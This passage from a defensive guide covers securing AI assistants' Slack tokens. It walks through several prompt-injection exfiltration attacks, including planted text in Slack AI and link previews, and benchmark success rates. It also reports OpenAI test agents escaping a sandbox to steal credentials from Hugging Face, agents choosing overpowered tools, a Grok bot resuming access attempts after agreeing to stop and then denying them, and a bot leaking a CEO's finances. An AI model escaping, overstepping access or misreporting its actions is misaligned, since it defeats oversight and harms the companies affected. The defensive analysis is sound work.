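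The usual compromise is to give the assistant narrow access and have it ask for permission whenever it needs more. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't realistically check the resulting stream of requests and turn on automatic approval. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. That rate is consistent with carelessness but doesn't prove it, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Parkinson and colleagues propose measuring how often people approve malicious requests, which would be more informative.

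There is also evidence against giving an assistant broad access and trusting the model to restrain itself. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The company has to decide only once to cut a scope, and the limit then holds however the model behaves and however tired the staff are.

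The objection is stronger for reading than for writing. Much of an assistant's usefulness comes from reading widely, and it can do this by searching with the permissions of the person who asks, without widening the bot's own token. Few tasks need an assistant that can post anywhere, change its name or delete things.

The company can also use the assistant's failures to decide what access to restore. If engineers had to paste log lines by hand in 9 of the last 20 incidents, that is enough reason to review whether to restore `files:read`, but a single such incident is not. Parkinson and colleagues suggest automatically proposing that a permission be added to the baseline when an agent has borrowed it in a set share of recent tasks, and removed when the agent hasn't used it. The owner still decides in both cases.

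## Keeping the token from being stolen

Removing scopes limits what a thief can do with a token but doesn't make the token harder to steal. If a vendor runs the assistant, the token is on the vendor's servers. Some companies and vendors use an integration broker, a firm that manages connections between other firms' apps and services, such as Slack and Gmail. The broker then holds the token. A company that runs its own assistant keeps the token on its own machine, often with forgotten copies in code, backups and logs.

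### On a vendor's servers

Drift, the chat product in the Salesloft theft, turned its conversations with visitors to companies' websites into sales leads in Salesforce. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft says its products have more than 5,000 customers. Google's threat-intelligence group warned that, besides Salesforce tokens, the attackers had taken valid tokens for hundreds of other services customers could connect, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure.

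| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The earliest known theft of Salesforce data |
| 18 August | The theft was still going on |
| 20 August | Salesloft reported a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, without mentioning stolen tokens |
| 26 August | Google disclosed that attackers were using tokens stolen from Salesloft |
| 28 August | Google told customers to invalidate every token connected to Salesloft, for any service, and Salesforce blocked Drift from both Salesforce and Slack |

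A customer who did exactly what Salesloft asked on 20 August replaced the Salesforce token and left the Slack token in place. Slack tokens don't expire by default, so one copied on 8 August could have worked for 20 days.

It is unclear whether the attackers used the Slack tokens. They did use some tokens for services other than Salesforce. Google found that they had read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Krebs on Security names no Slack workspace that they read, but it published its account on 1 September, while investigators were still working out how the attackers had got the tokens. The attackers also searched the Salesforce data for passwords and keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud and the data-storage service Snowflake, and Slack messages would have been just as useful for that.

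A customer can't secure a vendor's servers, but it can decide what the token there is able to do. If a company had connected Drift to Slack with `chat:write` alone, the thieves could have posted as Drift but read none of the company's messages. Before connecting an assistant, the company can also ask the vendor:

- whether it uses Slack's token rotation and restricts the token to its own network addresses
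- whether it keeps refresh tokens and the app's client secret apart from the access tokens
- which employees and internal tools can read customers' tokens
- whether it revokes the token when a customer disconnects.

Thieves still target vendors, and in June 2026 they attacked Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors. Each vendor with a Slack token adds another set of servers that its customers can't inspect, so it makes sense to disconnect products that staff no longer use.

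### At an integration broker

On 21 May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio, a broker that connects AI agents to other services. According to Composio (2026), the attacker tried many attacks generated with a language model until one gave access to an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported faulty connectors. The attacker used this tool to reach the systems that repair connectors automatically, then registered malicious tools in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs requests for customers, and was eventually able to run any code there. A monitoring tool that could only read error reports would have been much less useful to the attacker.

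Composio published a count of the leaked connections for each service:

| Service | Leaked connections |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 5,001 |
| Gmail | 12 |
| Strava, a fitness app | 5, including 1 internal test account |
| Jira, a project tracker | 2, including 1 internal test account |
| Slack | 1 |
| "Slackbot", a separate Slack connector | 1 internal test account |
| 20 other entries | 1 each, of which 16 were internal test accounts |

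The leak included 5,042 connections, about 0.3% of Composio's active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. GitHub accounts for 99% of the leaked connections. The attacker probably wanted source code and the keys developers leave in it, so the single leaked Slack connection is weak evidence of how well Composio protected Slack tokens in general. Composio doesn't give the scopes for that connection. The separate "Slackbot" entry suggests that the "Slack" connector acts for a person. If so, the customer may have lost a user token.

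The true number may also be higher. The attacker probably had access to a cache containing 5,241 API keys, which customers' apps use to send requests to Composio. If Composio's masking setting was off, a program with one of these keys could request a connected account's details and receive its access token. Composio deleted all keys created before the night of 22 May and says it doesn't know the impact beyond the listed connections.

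Composio then changed how it handles credentials:

- Its interface no longer returns access tokens, whatever the customer's masking setting.
- It restricted existing API keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the attack.
- It planned to show a new API key only once, when the customer creates it.
- It planned to let customers hold the encryption keys that protect their stored tokens.

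The first change, hiding tokens, would have helped most against stolen API keys. Someone with a key could still ask the broker to act on a connected account, but couldn't copy the Slack token and use it for months. Customer-held encryption keys protect against someone who copies the broker's database. They offer less protection against an attacker who can run code in the sandbox, because the broker needs a readable token when it sends a request to Slack, unless a separate system adds the token to the request.

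A broker is also an attractive target for attackers because one break-in can reach many companies. A company that runs an internal Slack app with its own token avoids this risk but is responsible for protecting the token.

### When the stolen token opens a mailbox

Some tokens can unlock other accounts. In April 2026, attackers who had broken into Context.ai, an AI vendor, used a Google Workspace grant to get into accounts at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Google Workspace covers email and documents, so a broad grant there can be more useful to a thief than a Slack token.

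Many services let people sign in by clicking a "magic link" sent to their email address. After the attack on its systems, Composio found that the attacker had stolen some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to sign in to other internal systems this way, without needing a password. Composio advises companies to turn off magic-link sign-in for supporting systems.

A Slack token can have the same effect if a company sends sign-in links or one-time codes to Slack. An assistant with `channels:history` can read these messages as they arrive if it is in the channel that receives them. The company should send them somewhere that no assistant can read.

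### On the company's own machine and in its logs

OpenClaw, the self-run assistant, needs its Slack token on the machine where it runs. The token is usually kept in a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Any program running under the same user account can normally read both. OpenClaw's model can too, if its owner has let it open files and run commands. Someone could then plant text telling the assistant to post its configuration file in a channel.

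Running the assistant on a developer's laptop is the riskiest arrangement, because the browser, downloads and dozens of other programs share one account. Running it on a separate server, or at least under a separate user account, limits which programs can access the token file. The company should also keep the file out of shared folders and code repositories, and remember that backups contain a copy.

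Logs are a less obvious place for tokens to leak. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-27003* (2026) reports that versions of OpenClaw before 2026.2.15 could expose the assistant's token for the chat service Telegram in their logs. Anyone who could read the logs could take over the bot. This mistake is easy to make because Telegram includes the token in the web address of every request, and software often logs the address when a request fails.

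Slack apps normally send the token in a request header instead, so a logged address doesn't reveal it, though detailed debugging logs may still include headers. An auditor can search the logs for `xoxb-`, `xoxp-` and `xapp-`, as well as `xoxe`, which marks tokens under rotation. Installing the fixed version of OpenClaw doesn't remove the token from old log files, or from copies already sent to a log-analysis service or attached to a support request, so anyone who ran an affected version with Telegram should replace the token.

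OpenClaw could also send a token to the wrong server. GitLab's *GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332* (2026) covers the assistant's optional Microsoft Teams extension, which downloads files and images attached to messages. If a server refused a download, OpenClaw could retry with its bearer token attached. Before doing so, it checked only whether the server's name ended in one of a list of allowed endings, some of which belonged to hosting services that many unrelated customers share.

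Suppose the list allows every name ending in `.host.example`. The company's files are at `company.host.example`, but anyone can rent a name like `stranger.host.example`. A stranger who does so sends the assistant a message that refers to an image there. When the stranger's server refuses the first request for the image, OpenClaw sends the token. GitLab rates the flaw as high severity (7.4 out of 10), and OpenClaw version 2026.2.1 fixes it. A short-lived token would have reduced the damage only a little, since the stranger could get a new one by sending another message.

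In both cases the software's developers fixed the fault, so a company can protect itself by installing updates quickly. It should also subscribe to security advisories for the assistant it runs, because it won't learn about a fault in OpenClaw through Slack or Teams.

### Slack tokens among Hugging Face's production secrets

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to news stories, the agents tried to extract messages from Hugging Face's internal Slack.

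There are two first-hand accounts. OpenAI's technical report refers to Hugging Face's "enterprise messaging platform". Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026, names Slack. Researchers from the startup Parse, the non-profit Palisade Research and other groups based it on public traces that the agents left behind.

OpenAI's timeline gives the route in some detail (times are UTC):

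1. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, where their owners had exposed them, and shared them with the other agents.
2. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset file made so that Hugging Face's server, while processing it, returned its own settings. These included credentials for the company's internal systems.
3. By 16:07 that day agents could run commands on the server. By 19:32 they were finding credentials among Hugging Face's production secrets, the passwords and keys its live systems use.
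4. At 21:06 an agent confirmed that a user token for the messaging platform worked.
5. On 12 July, agents collected three types of messaging token along with database credentials and dozens of keys for outside services. At 16:28 an agent confirmed that an app-level token worked too.

The three types match Slack's bot, user and app-level tokens. OpenAI also says agents accessed the messaging platform. Its timeline doesn't record where the first user token came from, whose it was or which scopes it had, but agents had been reading production secrets for an hour and a half when they tested the token.

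The accounts differ on whether the agents then managed to search Hugging Face's Slack. A section heading in Swarm traces states that they "accessed and searched" it to find information on their evaluation. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that they tried to search for and download private messages, and that it isn't clear whether they succeeded. The uncertainty arises because the researchers recovered about 60,000 programs and messages that the agents had written, but not the results of running the programs, according to Infobae's *Ataque de IA a Hugging Face* (2026), which summarises the New York Times coverage.

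The agents had working tokens, got into the platform and wrote programs to search it. It is unknown whether they obtained any private messages. A working user token without a search or history scope would have produced only `missing_scope` errors. Hugging Face could probably find out from its own records. Its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to several credentials used by its services and to a limited set of internal datasets.

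The agents searched for tokens systematically. According to Infobae, one agent kept a dictionary of credentials labelled "LOOT" and scored them to share the best five with the others. A company therefore can't count on an obscure token being overlooked among hundreds of other secrets.

Hugging Face's servers opened files that anyone could upload, and an attacker who took over one of those servers could reach the company's messaging tokens. Moving the tokens to a system that never handles outsiders' files would have added another barrier. An assistant that reads attachments from strangers, such as customers writing to a support channel, creates the same risk if its token is on the machine that opens the files.

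### Secret stores

A secret store, also called a vault, is a service that keeps tokens and passwords encrypted and gives each one only to authorised programs. When the assistant's software starts, it proves its identity to the store, for example with a credential that the cloud provider issues to its server. The store checks that the software is allowed to have the Slack token, sends it and records the request. The software then keeps the token in memory and never writes it to a file.

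Keeping the token in a secrets store removes the copies in code, configuration files and backups, and leaves only one place to update when someone replaces the token. A store would not have helped with the OpenClaw faults, though, because the software had to hold the token to use it, and then logged it or sent it to the wrong server.

The store's access rules matter as much as its encryption. On 19 July, in a separate run, OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets-management service, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. The agents didn't have to break the encryption, because they were using an identity that was allowed to read the secrets.

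At the invented 400-person company, the incident assistant's identity should be able to read only one secret, its own Slack token. If the identity can read the whole store, someone who takes over the assistant also gets the finance system's password, and limiting the assistant's scopes hardly helps. An auditor can check this in a few minutes by listing which identities can read the Slack token and what else each can read.

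### Replacing tokens every 12 hours

With token rotation turned on, a Slack access token lasts 12 hours. Before it expires, the app sends Slack its client secret and the refresh token that came with the access token, and Slack returns a new access token and a new refresh token. Each refresh token works once.

What a thief gains depends on how much they copied:

| What the thief has | How long the access lasts |
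|---|---|
| Access token | Until it expires, at most 12 hours |
| Access and refresh tokens, but no client secret | Normally the same, since the thief can't complete the exchange |
| Both tokens and the client secret | Until someone revokes it, if the thief refreshes before the app does |
| Continuing control of the server that holds all of these | As long as the control lasts, because the thief can copy each new pair |

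A refresh token works only once, so a stolen copy is useless if the app refreshes first. If the thief refreshes first, the app's next attempt fails and the assistant stops working, which gives the company a warning. Staff may mistake this for an ordinary fault and reinstall the app, so the company should treat an unexplained refresh failure as a possible theft.

Many apps keep the access token, refresh token and client secret in one database or file, so anyone who copies it gets all three. Token rotation is far more useful when the client secret is stored separately.

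Rotation works better against long intrusions than quick ones. The theft of Salesforce data through Drift lasted at least ten days. If the thieves had been using only rotating Slack access tokens, without refresh tokens, each stolen token would have stopped working within 12 hours. But Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity for a window of 8 hours and 10 minutes, which is shorter than the life of a Slack access token.

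In the earlier example of the invented company, copying the two million messages takes 200 minutes at Slack's recommended batch size and 40 minutes at the largest. If the theft happens at a random moment in the token's 12 hours, the thief has six hours left on average. The chance that enough time remains to copy everything is (720 − 200) ÷ 720, or about 72%, at the recommended size and 94% at the largest. Rotation would usually fail to protect the archive if the token could read all of it, but it would stop the thief from reading next week's messages or posting as the assistant next week.

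If the cut-down incident assistant's 12 channels hold 1% of the messages, a thief could copy those 20,000 messages in about two minutes. The company protects that history by choosing the channels carefully, because 12-hour tokens barely help.

The assistant's software has to support rotation, and a developer who turns it on for a Slack app can't turn it off again, so the company should try it first on a copy of the app. Any existing long-lived token has to be exchanged for an expiring one, and someone should then check with `auth.test` that the old token no longer works. Rotation doesn't cover the app-level `xapp-` token, which has to be replaced by hand.

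Microsoft Graph tokens are already short-lived, so the client secret that renews them is what needs protecting. Discord bot tokens don't expire. A developer can replace one only by resetting it, which immediately breaks every running copy of the bot until it has the new token.

### Restricting where the token works

A Slack app's developer can list the network addresses from which Slack will accept the app's tokens. A thief who uses a stolen token from any other address gets an error. Unlike rotation, this blocks a stolen token immediately, and it is easy to set up for an assistant that runs on one server with a fixed address.

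Restricting a token to known IP addresses works less well for software without a fixed address. When Composio restricted its customers' API keys to recently used addresses, some valid requests began to fail because the customer was on a VPN or their network had given them a new address. Composio advised customers without fixed addresses to create an unrestricted key, which removes the protection. A better answer is to send the assistant's traffic through a single gateway with a fixed address.

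A vendor sets the list for its own assistant. If it hosts all its customers' assistants on the same servers, it can restrict every customer's token at once, so it has little excuse for leaving the list empty.

An address list doesn't stop an attacker who works from an allowed address. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents ran commands on the company's own servers, so any request from there would have looked normal. They also stole a VPN key, connected an outside machine to the company's private network and got around the network limits that protected its source code. If a company's Slack list includes the address of its VPN, anyone who has stolen both the token and a VPN key can use the token. The list should contain only the address of the assistant's server.

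It is hard to tell whether an address list would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face's messages. OpenAI reports that the agents tested the user token through "multiple relay chains", meaning that the requests passed through other services. A list would have blocked the requests if the last of those was an outside service, but might not have if it was a compromised Hugging Face server.

### Keeping the token outside the sandbox

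Rotation and address lists limit a copied token. A credential proxy tries to make sure that the assistant never has a token to copy. The assistant runs in a sandbox, and the proxy is a small program outside it through which all the assistant's requests have to pass. A request to Slack then works like this:

1. The assistant asks for a thread in an incident channel, sending a request with no token or with a meaningless placeholder.
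2. The proxy checks that the request is for Slack's exact address and is of a permitted kind.
3. The proxy adds the real token and forwards the request to Slack.
4. Slack replies to the proxy, which removes anything that resembles a credential and passes on the rest.

If planted text tells the assistant to print its token, the assistant has no token to print. Someone who takes over the sandbox can't steal the token either. They can only send requests through the proxy while they control the sandbox, and the proxy can record every request.

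The proxy can also apply limits that Slack's scopes can't, such as the one-thread filter suggested earlier for the incident assistant. A proxy like this would have prevented the OpenClaw fault with Teams if it had compared the whole server name.

Proxies can fail. In OpenAI's test environment, agents had no direct internet access and got software packages through a server running Artifactory, a program that stores and delivers them. Artifactory sat between the sandbox and the outside world, as a credential proxy would, though it wasn't one. Agents used it to get out of the sandbox.

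In June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn an ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new tasks. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. On 13 July, they ran code on the server itself and stole its token-signing key, which let them make their own administrator tokens.

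OpenAI also lists "bearer reflection" among the ways its agents obtained credentials. This presumably means getting a server to repeat back the token it had just received. A credential proxy that attaches the token to requests for any address is open to the same attack, since a server could return the full request to the assistant. The proxy should therefore add the Slack token only to requests for Slack, and check replies for the token.

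A credential proxy should therefore be much simpler than Artifactory. It needs no plugins or user accounts, and it needs to reach only a short list of services. It should run on a separate machine, or at least under a separate account, because anyone who breaks out of the model's tools can reach a proxy in the same container as the assistant. Each assistant should have its own proxy credential, so the company can shut off one assistant without stopping the others.

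Buying the proxy as a service has the same problem as using a broker, because the vendor holds many companies' tokens. Running it internally takes engineering time that a small company may not have. A secret store, an address list and timely updates are probably enough for an assistant with three scopes in 12 public channels. The case for a proxy is much stronger if the assistant can run code, opens files from outsiders or acts with employees' user tokens.

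## Stopping people from misusing the assistant without its token

A credential proxy keeps the token away from the assistant, but it still adds the token to every permitted request, including requests that an attacker has caused the assistant to make. Someone who can get the model to read their text may therefore be able to read a private channel or post as the assistant without seeing its token. Address lists and 12-hour tokens don't block these requests, because they come from the right server with a valid token. An assistant can also expose private information without an attacker, by posting a correct answer in the wrong channel.

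### Planted text in Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI, the assistant built into Slack, answers questions about a workspace's messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by a security company in August 2024, showed how one colleague could use it to get another's private messages:

1. An employee keeps a secret, such as an API key, in a private channel.
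2. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction to the model there.
3. The employee asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches the employee's private messages and all public channels, and gives the model both messages together.
4. The model follows the planted instruction and replies with a link that has the key in its address.
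5. The employee clicks the link, which sends the key to the attacker's website.

Per-user delegation didn't prevent the attack, because the search stayed within the employee's permissions. Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the employee would have had trouble working out what had happened.

PromptArmor overstated the risk when it said attackers could steal anything a user had put in a private channel. The victim had to ask a question that brought together the private message and the attacker's message, and then click the link.

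PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that any member can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior". That was true, but it didn't explain how the key had left the private channel. PromptArmor went public on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) didn't say what the patch changed. It said the attack needed an existing account and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

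Slack AI had also begun reading uploaded files and Google Drive documents on 14 August. PromptArmor hadn't tested these, but thought it highly likely that an outside document could deliver the same kind of instruction if an employee uploaded it. The attacker would then not need an account.

### Link previews and other newer routes

When a link appears in a message, chat platforms often fetch the page to show its title and picture. The fetch sends the link's full address to the website, so a secret in the address leaks even if nobody clicks the link. Willison (2024), a developer who blogs about AI security, described this danger the day after Slack's patch.

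In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrated this attack on current assistants. OpenClaw was exposed by default when connected to Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams (with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants) among the affected platforms.

Researchers found other ways in during 2026:

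- A Slack or WhatsApp notification on an Android phone could carry instructions to Google's Gemini assistant, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. A company's list of connected Slack apps may not show an assistant that reads messages this way.
- A single crafted link could make Rovo, the assistant from the workplace-software company Atlassian, leak company data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.
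- ChatGPT could hand a victim's email to an attacker's session through an internal package server that both accounts' sandboxes could reach. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the victim first had to receive a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker. OpenAI has closed this path.

### Weak checks on who is asking

An assistant's software should check who sent an instruction before the model acts on it. OpenClaw has settings for this, but flaws in 2026 let people get around them on Slack.

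The first concerned slash commands. In versions before 2026.2.14, anyone who could send the assistant a direct message could run privileged commands if the owner had set the direct-message policy to "open", according to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database. An owner might choose that setting to let all staff chat with the assistant and expect the separate allowlist to restrict the commands, but the allowlist didn't restrict them.

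Versions before 2026.5.3 could match allowlist entries to Slack display names, which people can change, so a colleague could pass as an approved engineer by taking that engineer's name. GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) rates this flaw 8.1 out of 10. Administrators should update and list people by Slack user ID, which stays the same when someone changes their name.

Before version 2026.2.25, OpenClaw could also accept some button clicks and form submissions without fully checking who sent them. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) explains that an unauthorised workspace member could add text to a session in progress, and rates the flaw 6.5. The confirmation buttons recommended earlier therefore help only if the software checks who clicked them.

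Version 2026.5.3 or later should contain all three fixes. A company can test them with an account that isn't on the allowlist. The tester changes the account's display name to match an approved person's, then sends the assistant a direct message, runs a slash command and clicks a button. The assistant should ignore all three.

The security company Tego AI (2026) reported a related problem in Claude Tag. In its tests, Claude responded to messages, including some from bots, that contained the text "@Claude" but no real Slack mention. The messages told Claude to use the company's own connection to fetch internal information, publish it in Slack and delete the original. Anthropic disputes that such text starts a session under the default settings. Tego AI sells products for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the finding.

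A company can check this by having a webhook post the same characters in a test channel. The answer matters most in channels with automated feeds, because an error report or support ticket can include words that a customer wrote. Even if bots can't summon Claude, their messages may still influence it, because Claude Tag works from the channel's history as well as the message that summoned it, according to Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026).

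### A private report in an executive channel

In October 2026 an AI agent posted the personal finances of Shane Mac, chief executive of the messaging company XMTP Labs, in a company Slack channel. Mac told Business Insider about it on 9 October, according to МирТесен's *ИИ-агент слил финансовые данные своего пользователя*. The Austrian news site Heute gives more detail.

According to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, Mac used several of xAI's Grok bots as personal assistants. One had access to his bank account and was supposed to send him a private summary each month. Another had access to the company's Slack. The finance bot couldn't post in Slack, but the two bots could message each other, and the summary ended up in the executive channel under Mac's name. Other executives could see his balance, income and spending for about two hours.

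According to Mac, one bot chose the executive channel for its report because the other bot had the title "CFO". He said nobody had asked for the post, and he switched off all his personal connectors for the time being. It is unclear what triggered the post.

Unlike in the earlier finance-chief example, nobody had asked a question in the channel, and each bot's permissions looked safe when considered separately. An auditor should count assistants that can message each other as one assistant with all their permissions combined. In Mac's case, the combined assistant could read a bank account and post to colleagues.

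### How often planted text works

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents resist manipulation. They built working copies of more than 50 services, including Slack, and had an automated attacker refine its attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1. They then replayed the successful ones against other agents. An attack counted as a success only if the simulated service showed that the harm had happened.

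Averaged over the agents, attacks in the simulated Slack succeeded 43.73% of the time when a third party planted the instructions and 50.98% when the attacker was the user. When the researchers asked for the same kinds of harm in plain words across all the simulated workplace services, no agent complied. An agent that refuses an obviously malicious request may still carry out a disguised one.

The Slack figures are rough because they come from a set of 107 planted-text tasks and 78 direct ones that also covered ten other workplace services. The researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on one agent, so a typical attacker would probably succeed less often.

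Results for planted text across all 11 workplace services varied a great deal:

| Agent software and model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 65.9% | 89.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | 76.4% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 42.4% | 88.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.1% | 61.0% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.3% | 91.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1% | 82.7% |

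GPT-5.2 was much harder to manipulate in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's software, though it also completed fewer ordinary tasks there. Attacks succeeded least often against the open model GPT-OSS-120B (7.2%), mostly because the model was weak. It completed the user's task in only 43 of the 107 cases, so it often failed before the attack could work.

Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action before refusing it. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because the software sends several tool requests at once. A refusal in the chat doesn't prove that nothing happened, so an administrator should check the connected service's log.

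Planted text was also less effective in messages and documents than in add-ons. With Gemini 3 Pro, 26.7% of attacks through content in the simulated services succeeded, compared with 63.4% through tool descriptions and 83.3% through skills, which are instruction files that teach an agent a task. A company should review a third-party skill as carefully as a new Slack app.

### Model training and filters

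Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or add a filter that scans text for them. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither helps once an attack has succeeded.

Even the 11.1% success rate in the table is high when an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 1 − 0.889¹⁰, or about 69%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent and newer models may resist better, but anyone with a workspace account can easily post ten messages.

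Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a training method called SecAlign in a simulated smart home. They combined the owner's request to read messages from guests with an attacker's order to open the front door. They report that the attack remained highly feasible but don't give a success rate. Because they placed the attacker's order alongside the owner's request, the test is weaker evidence about instructions hidden in a message that the model reads later.

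The paper also cites earlier studies in which attackers adjusted their text until machine-learning detectors missed it. Filters are still useful for catching crude attacks and alerting security staff to attempts.

### Limiting outgoing links

The software that posts the assistant's messages can restrict links whatever the model writes, even if it has been tricked. On Slack, an app can turn off previews by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false on each message. The posting software, not the model, should set these. When PromptArmor turned off previews in OpenClaw's Telegram settings, the data stopped reaching its test site, though a person could still click the link.

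Companies can also limit where links lead, but a broad list of trusted sites can still let data out. The email app Superhuman let its assistant load images from docs.google.com. In January 2026 Willison explained that Google Forms, which is on the same domain, saves data sent in a web address, so an attacker could collect data there. Superhuman has fixed this.

An exact address is safer because nobody can add a secret to it. Claude's web-fetching tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. But Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in this design in July. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, OpenAI's agents automatically open only addresses that an independent crawler has already seen on the public web, and they warn the user about others.

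These rules don't address an attacker inside the workspace, who may not need a link. In Tego AI's demonstration, Claude published the internal information in Slack, where anyone in the channel could read it.

### Asking a person first

An approval step also works when the model is fooled, as long as the software enforces it and the person reads the request. NewCore, a security company, routes its employees' AI agents through a gateway that requires the employee to approve each request. The gateway rejects any request that nobody approves within three minutes.

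Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the gateway blocked 31 requests from two Grok bots over five days in 2026. The bots tried to reach Slack, Gmail, GitHub and other services without being asked, sometimes while their owners' laptops were off. One employee turned down a bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and the bot agreed to stop but started again the next morning. When an employee asked about the requests, the bot denied making any.

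xAI told NewCore that the requests came from a background check-in feature. Administrators can now turn the feature off, but it is on by default. Telling an assistant to stop is therefore a poor substitute for changing a setting or removing its access.

The 31 blocked requests show that refusing by default works when nobody responds. They are weak evidence of whether people notice a bad request among many good ones, and the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier is a reason to doubt that they do. Approval requests should be rare and should show the exact action and destination, taken from the software rather than the model's description.

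### Separating untrusted text from private channels

If an assistant never reads private channels, planted text can't make it reveal them. A company can use one assistant for channels that contain text from customers or other outsiders and another for private channels, each with its own token. The XMTP case shows that the two assistants also must not be able to message each other.

Slack AI's flaw is harder to prevent this way, because the planted text was in a public channel and the useful answer was in a private one. The assistant could search public and private channels separately, using a fresh model session for each, and show the answers side by side. It would then be worse at questions that require combining information from both.

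IsolateGPT builds this kind of separation into a single assistant. It gives each tool its own compartment and model, while a central model makes the plan. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it stopped every attack in a simulated Slack. But when they planted instructions in a document store that fed the central model, 43% to 55% of the attacks succeeded. A Slack search that feeds the central model would probably carry the same risk.

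CaMeL uses one model to plan the steps from the user's request alone and another to read untrusted text, which can't change the plan. Ji and colleagues got around this by planting text that supplied a false ID. When a homeowner asked the assistant to give house access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message, it followed the correct plan but used the attacker's ID from the planted text. A request to add "the new colleague Jason mentioned" to a private channel could fail in the same way, so the person asking should name the account.

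### Tracking where the data came from

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which applies fixed rules outside the model, an approach that security engineers call mandatory access control. It works as follows:

1. The company labels each tool according to whether it returns unchecked outside content or personal data, whether it changes anything, and how sensitive that change is.
2. While the assistant works on a request, SEAgent records which tools and agents have passed information to which others.
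3. Before each new tool request, SEAgent compares this path with its rules and then allows the request, blocks it or asks the user.

One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive change if the assistant has already read unchecked outside content. Another blocks email after the assistant has read highly sensitive personal data. These requests fail even if planted text has completely misled the model, because the rules depend on the sequence of steps and not on the model's reasoning.

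The table compares SEAgent with IsolateGPT and an undefended agent. The attack figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated services that includes Slack. The other figures come from API-Bank, a set of tasks using 52 general-purpose tools.

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, all four AgentDojo suites | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
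| Correct results, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Harmless two-tool tasks flagged as attacks | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks with three or more tools flagged as attacks | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |
| Average time, three or more tools | 15.5 seconds | 64.4 seconds | 12.8 seconds |

SEAgent's false alarms came from only two tasks. In both, the assistant read Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unchecked, before recording health data or booking an appointment. SEAgent did worse in a second test that included its memory component, where it got 50.00% of two-tool tasks right and the undefended agent got 74.39%.

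The 0% for Slack depends on correct labels. The false alarms are from other tools, so it is unclear how much ordinary Slack work the rules would block. Like the refusal rule of Parkinson and colleagues, the first rule could block every incident summary if the company labelled the thread as unchecked outside content and posting as moderately sensitive. If the company labelled posting as low sensitivity instead, planted text could make the assistant post. The company would need a narrower rule that checks where the assistant is posting. SEAgent supports this because its rules can examine the details of a request.

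SEAgent also allows any request that no rule covers. Its email rule wouldn't have stopped Mac's finance report, but a similar rule for Slack posts could have if one SEAgent system had been monitoring both bots. Because the rules apply to tool requests, they could miss a leak like Slack AI's, where the secret was in a link in the answer itself. A company that tracks data this way still needs to limit links.

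### Applying this to the incident assistant

All 400 employees of the invented company can write in the 12 public incident channels, so the company should assume that the model will at some point read planted text. The assistant's three scopes keep private channels and files out of its reach, but it could still post false messages. The company can limit this with a few fixed controls:

- The proxy accepts a reply only in the thread where the engineer mentioned the assistant, and refuses direct messages.
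- The proxy removes links to anything outside the company's own systems and turns off previews.
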